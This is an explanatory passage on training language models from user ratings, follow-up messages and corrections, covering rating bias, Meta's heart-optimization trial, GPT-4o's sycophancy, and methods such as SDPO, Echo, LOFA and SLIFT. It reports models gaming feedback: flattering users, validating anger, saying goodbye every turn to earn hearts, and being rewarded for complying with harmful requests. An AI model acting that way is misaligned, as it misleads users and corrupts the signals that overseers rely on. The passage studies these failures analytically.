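As with paired comparisons, a chatbot's log records which answer each rating belongs to. But an answer may contain hundreds of *tokens* (the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time), and a rating doesn't identify which tokens were good.

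A single score can still train the model because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. To make a good answer more likely, training raises the probability of every token in it:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,A \sum_{i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer, and $y_{<i}$ are the tokens before it. $A$ is the answer's score minus the average score for that prompt, and it is the same for every token. This is COACH's update with a whole answer as the action.

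Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of Australia four times. Every answer begins "The capital is", one continues with "Canberra" and three with "Sydney". The correct answer scores 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.25. Subtracting the average from each score gives "Canberra" +0.75 and "Sydney" -0.25 three times. "The capital is" appears in all four answers, so its adjustments add up to 0 and its probability doesn't change. Training therefore changes only the probability of the city names, even though nobody marked which word made an answer right or wrong.

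If the correct answer also ended with "Hope that helps!", that phrase would get +0.75 too. It would lose this undeserved credit only by appearing in enough low-scoring answers. Long answers therefore need more ratings, because more tokens get credit or blame for a result they didn't affect.

Users have rated only answers from an earlier version of the model, so a reward model usually scores the new answers the model gives during training.

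Agents that use tools have the same problem on a larger scale. A user who dislikes how an agent booked a trip may be objecting to its questions, its use of old conversations or its long reply. In *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the user's single reaction to every choice behind the interaction, and to pairs of choices. Comparing interactions that combine the choices differently can then separate their effects. In a test with artificial preferences, the method raised the personalized reward by 0.077, on feedback that ranged from -1 to 1, but had no clear effect on how many tasks the agent completed.

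### When satisfied and dissatisfied users rate at different rates

A larger problem than the number of ratings is who gives them. In a constructed example, a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 satisfy the user. Of the satisfied users, 2% press thumbs-up, and of the dissatisfied ones, 6% press thumbs-down:

| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 800 | 200 |
| Share that users rate | 2% | 6% |
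| Ratings | 16 approvals | 12 disapprovals |
| No rating | 784 | 188 |

Measured approval is 16 out of 28, or 57%, while true approval is 80%. Collecting more ratings doesn't correct this error, because a million answers would produce 28,000 ratings and 57% would still be approvals.

If $p$ is the true share of satisfied users, and $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users respond, then

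$$\frac{\text{approvals}}{\text{disapprovals}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{r_+}{r_-}$$

In the example, the true ratio of 4 to 1 appears as 4 to 3 in the feedback. A company that knew both response rates could recover the true ratio by dividing 16 by 0.02 and 12 by 0.06. To estimate the rates, it would have to ask a random sample of the silent users whether they were satisfied, and some of them wouldn't answer either. An agent that interpreted silence as SABL does would learn little from it here, raising its estimate that an answer was good from 80% to only 80.7%.

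The bias does not change which of two models scores higher if the ratio of response rates is the same for both. But a model can change that ratio. Suppose a second, friendlier model satisfies only 700 users in 1,000, but 4% of those satisfied users press thumbs-up because they enjoy its tone. It gets 28 approvals and 18 disapprovals, an approval rate of 61%, so it appears better than the first. Training on these ratings would favour friendliness over correctness.

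### What happened when Meta optimized for hearts

Han and colleagues trained a language model on this kind of reaction. They chose hearts over thumbs-up because hearts correlated more strongly with whether new users were still active in their second week. They built a set of a million examples from the chatbot's logs, labelling each example 1 if the user had given a heart and 0 otherwise. They increased the share of hearts in the set to 10% so that the reward model had enough positive examples to learn from.

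A label of 0 therefore covers both bad answers and good answers that users didn't mark with a heart. The reward model predicts the chance that a user is satisfied and also reacts. In the constructed example, that chance is 1.6% for the first model and 2.8% for the friendlier one.

The model in training, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the best-scoring one. Other reward models scored helpfulness and safety, on separate sets of prompts. Meta then randomly assigned live users to one of three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts. Each version received at least a million prompts:

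| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | About 1,097 (+9.7%) | -4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | About 1,280 (+28%) | -16% | 2.8% |

The larger gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller one is less certain, with a 95% interval from under 1% to almost 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though one person can send many.

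The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Answers became more cheerful, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even when the user had typed gibberish. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, because people often gave one at the end of a conversation. Some of those hearts may have been thanks for earlier help, in which case the goodbye was credited for previous answers, just as a late button press can reward a robot's latest move instead of the one before.

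The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals because users rarely reward them. But it predicted hearts very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts from live users. The problem was that hearts measure only part of what makes an answer good, and the chatbot had learned other ways to get them.

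### The part that ratings played in GPT-4o's sycophancy

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

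OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift.

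OpenAI's account suggests that ratings were probably one of several causes of the model's sycophancy. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and gave no figure for how much the ratings contributed. People sometimes cite the case as proof that thumbs-up ratings made the model sycophantic, which is a stronger claim than the account supports.

According to the same account, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off before the release. OpenAI went ahead because it had no specific test for sycophancy and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI's trials with users measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and usage. If ratings favour flattery, a trial that relies on them will favour it too, so it can't independently check a model trained on the same ratings.

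OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should reduce the reward for flattery that users enjoy at first but later regret. But it brings back the problem of delay, since a user who stays for a month has seen hundreds of answers. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users return, can be much harder to model than heart reactions.

### Learning from the user's next message

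A follow-up message often explains what was wrong, which a rating can't. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use it to judge each token separately. Their method, SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), shows the model the original prompt together with the user's next message, $o$, and measures how much this changes the probability of each token it had written:

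$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model writes "YES, water is wet." and the user complains that they wanted only YES or NO. If the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers that of the comma from 0.6 to 0.06, "YES" gets a score of +0.59 and the comma gets -2.3. Training then makes the model more likely to write "YES" and less likely to continue after it, whereas a thumbs-down would have penalized both.

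The method needs no reward model or stronger teacher. When the next message is unrelated to the answer, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing. If the user never replies, it has nothing to learn from. WildFeedback is a feedback-rich selection of about 20,000 WildChat conversations, but Kleine Buening and colleagues had to leave out around 6,000 of them because they end after a single answer.

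They trained several models on the other 14,000 conversations, which contain about 50,000 follow-ups. They also tried the same number of conversations chosen at random from WildChat. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
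| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (difficult prompts) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and a good part of them comes from choosing conversations with clear feedback. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on ArenaHard's difficult prompts. All these models learned from complaints about answers that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, so they weren't correcting their own mistakes. A model might learn more from new conversations that users have with it during training.

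The paper also reports much larger effects when the model adapted to a single user, played by another language model that also judged the results. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, the trained model beat its original version more than 85% of the time. When the user's taste reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. But the simulated user always replied, and its replies followed the taste that the researchers had given it.

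SDPO also doesn't distinguish reasonable requests from harmful ones. A user who keeps pushing for unsafe answers provides the same kind of signal as one who corrects a mistake.

### Learning from what users finally wrote or bought

Programmers often correct a bad suggestion because they need working code. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Tencent's code-completion model on the corrected code. When the model suggests code at the cursor, Echo records the text on either side. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, Echo treats the code now between the two sides as the right answer. Another language model trims this to the part the programmer needed at the time of the suggestion, and automatic checks remove faulty examples. The completion model then learns to write that part by ordinary supervised learning.

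This gives the model a full correction without a user rating. The model can also learn when to suggest nothing from places where the programmer added no code. Such places made up about one in eleven examples, because with a larger share the model made suggestions too rarely.

The 50,000 training examples amount to less than 2% of the requests that Tencent Cloud's programmers send in a day. Over five months, the share of suggestions they accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of all code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, which suggests that acceptance didn't rise just because the model made only easy suggestions. Among users outside the company, acceptance rose from 25.0% to 37.6%.

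This evidence is unusually relevant because it comes from real users doing their normal work. But the team kept improving the system during the five months the figures cover, so unlike Meta's randomized test, they don't isolate the effect of one change. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that the final code may be a quick fix that the programmer intends to replace. For tasks that last days or weeks, they expect it to be hard to work out which suggestion contributed to the result.

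Purchases have that problem already. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, combine them with follow-up messages in a method called LOFA. It first selects conversations that ended in a purchase and has the agent rank products again. If the product that the user bought is in place $r$ of the top ten, the reward is

$$\frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

The agent earns a reward of 1 for ranking the purchased product first, 0.5 for third, 0.29 for tenth and 0 for anywhere outside the top ten. GRPO then adjusts the agent by comparing several answers to the same request. The reward is available as soon as the agent has ranked the products, because the log already contains the purchase. But the reward treats every other product as wrong, including any the user never saw but would have liked better, and it leaves out users who bought nothing.

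LOFA's second stage resembles SDPO and can use conversations in which the user bought nothing. A copy of the agent receives the user's next message and a language model's explanation of what the user disliked, and the agent learns to match the copy's token probabilities. If the user changed the subject or gave up, LOFA discards the example instead of inferring a reason.

Zhang and colleagues report that their method gave better recommendations and more helpful answers than competing methods on real shopping logs. Tests on logs can't show whether live shoppers would have bought more or been happier with what they bought.

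### How far a correction should reach

Some user complaints should not change how a model answers other people. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan, the model should not learn to make every pasta recipe vegan. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give this example in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They used a language model to check complaints from real conversations, and it judged that only 48% should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of these judgments.

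*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into training. Its method, SLIFT, splits each message into points and classifies each one against the original request. A point is a *Fix* if every fully correct answer must satisfy it, such as the correction of a false fact. It is a *Spec* if it only selects among correct answers, such as a request for a kitchen analogy. Anything else, such as an unrelated request for a poem, is *Null* and produces no update.

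SLIFT then trains two small add-ons for the same model. The first learns from the Fixes, using a version of SDPO, and changes how the model answers by default. An extra loss term keeps the model's other behaviour close to what it was. The second add-on learns from the Specs. It reads the request and the finished answer, then leaves the answer alone or suggests a refinement, which the first add-on works into the answer.

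Li and colleagues report strong results on two datasets, WildFB, which comes from real conversations, and MemoryBench, which contains simulated feedback. The method depends on the model sorting each point correctly, because if it misclassifies one person's preference as a Fix, that preference becomes the default for everybody.

Of the methods that train on users' reactions, only Meta's and Tencent's have live-user results reported here. SDPO and LOFA learned from real people's conversations, but their scores came from benchmarks or old logs. It therefore matters whether automatic judges can recognize when feedback has improved an answer.

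### Is the feedback too noisy, or are the judges missing it?

Liu and colleagues found reasons to distrust even positive feedback. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average and, in one of the two collections studied, also lower in quality. Many came from people who praised a model for complying with a harmful request. Training a model to repeat whatever earned praise would therefore reward it for some harmful answers.

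They focused on complaints instead. A stronger model than the one in the log answered each prompt twice, once from the prompt alone and once with the original answer and the user's complaint. A reward model given only the original prompt scored the second answer higher 19% of the time, compared with 48% when it was also given the complaint. Training on the content of complaints helped with short questions from the MTBench benchmark, but not with the longer and more complex ones in WildBench.

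Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that the judges were at fault. They planted errors in good answers and asked two models to improve them, with and without feedback that pointed to the error. They did the same with real answers and real complaints. The last column covers only the cases where the version with feedback fixed the problem and the other didn't, so a good judge should choose it every time:

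| Answers and model | Fixed with feedback | Fixed without | Judge chose the fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 95.6% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, small model | 77.9% | 42.7% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints, large model | 89% | 70% | 34% |
| Real complaints, small model | 53% | 26% | 54% |

They suspect that a model has trouble seeing errors it couldn't have fixed alone. When the large model acted as judge, it chose the fixed version 87.7% of the time for errors it could correct without help, and 72.2% for errors it had needed feedback to correct.

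The results with planted errors are convincing, but the feedback in those tests was always right, because the program that planted the error also wrote the complaint. The real complaints are a better test of feedback from users, but their outcomes were measured much less reliably. A language model judged whether each complaint had been dealt with, and it agreed with a human only slightly better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with a kappa of 0.81 for planted errors. The experiments also tested whether feedback helps a model revise one answer, not whether training on many such revisions makes it better at new questions, so both papers could be right.

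### Users who say thank you for a failed task

Even a small share of wrong lessons could build up if a model keeps training on its own work. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated this over periods of two weeks to a year. A small language model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. Most of the tasks came from WebShop, a simulated online shop. Another program simulated the user and reacted to each attempt in words.

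When the model judged its own work, it improved at first and then got worse. Kongsilp therefore built a "feedback sense", a second small model that read the user's reaction but never saw the result. One version mistook polite remarks from users who had given up for approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after training on those remarks on the first night. The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and learned nothing from vague replies. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to a model trained on the true outcomes. They then slowly got worse, and by day 60 they were no better than the models that judged themselves. Almost all of their lessons were still correct, but there were few of them.

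A collapse can reinforce itself because a model that fails more often gets worse training examples, even if the judge is as accurate as before. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successful attempts and 10% of failed ones, and the model learns from the accepted attempts. If the model succeeds half the time, 100 attempts give 45 good examples and 5 bad ones, so 10% are bad. If it succeeds only 20% of the time, 31% of the examples are bad, and at 10% success half of them are.

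Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons ended up performing worse (rank correlation of -0.81). The bad lessons may not have caused the worse performance, since a model that is already failing will also produce more of them.

In Kongsilp's other benchmark, τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, the customers couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked. The feedback sense read their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway.

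Simulated users and models this small can't show how often real assistants would have this problem, but its cause doesn't depend on the simulation. SDPO's simulated users only had to judge the tone of a summary, which a user can do by reading it. But a customer who is told that a refund is on its way will probably say thank you, and may not find out for a week that nobody sent it.
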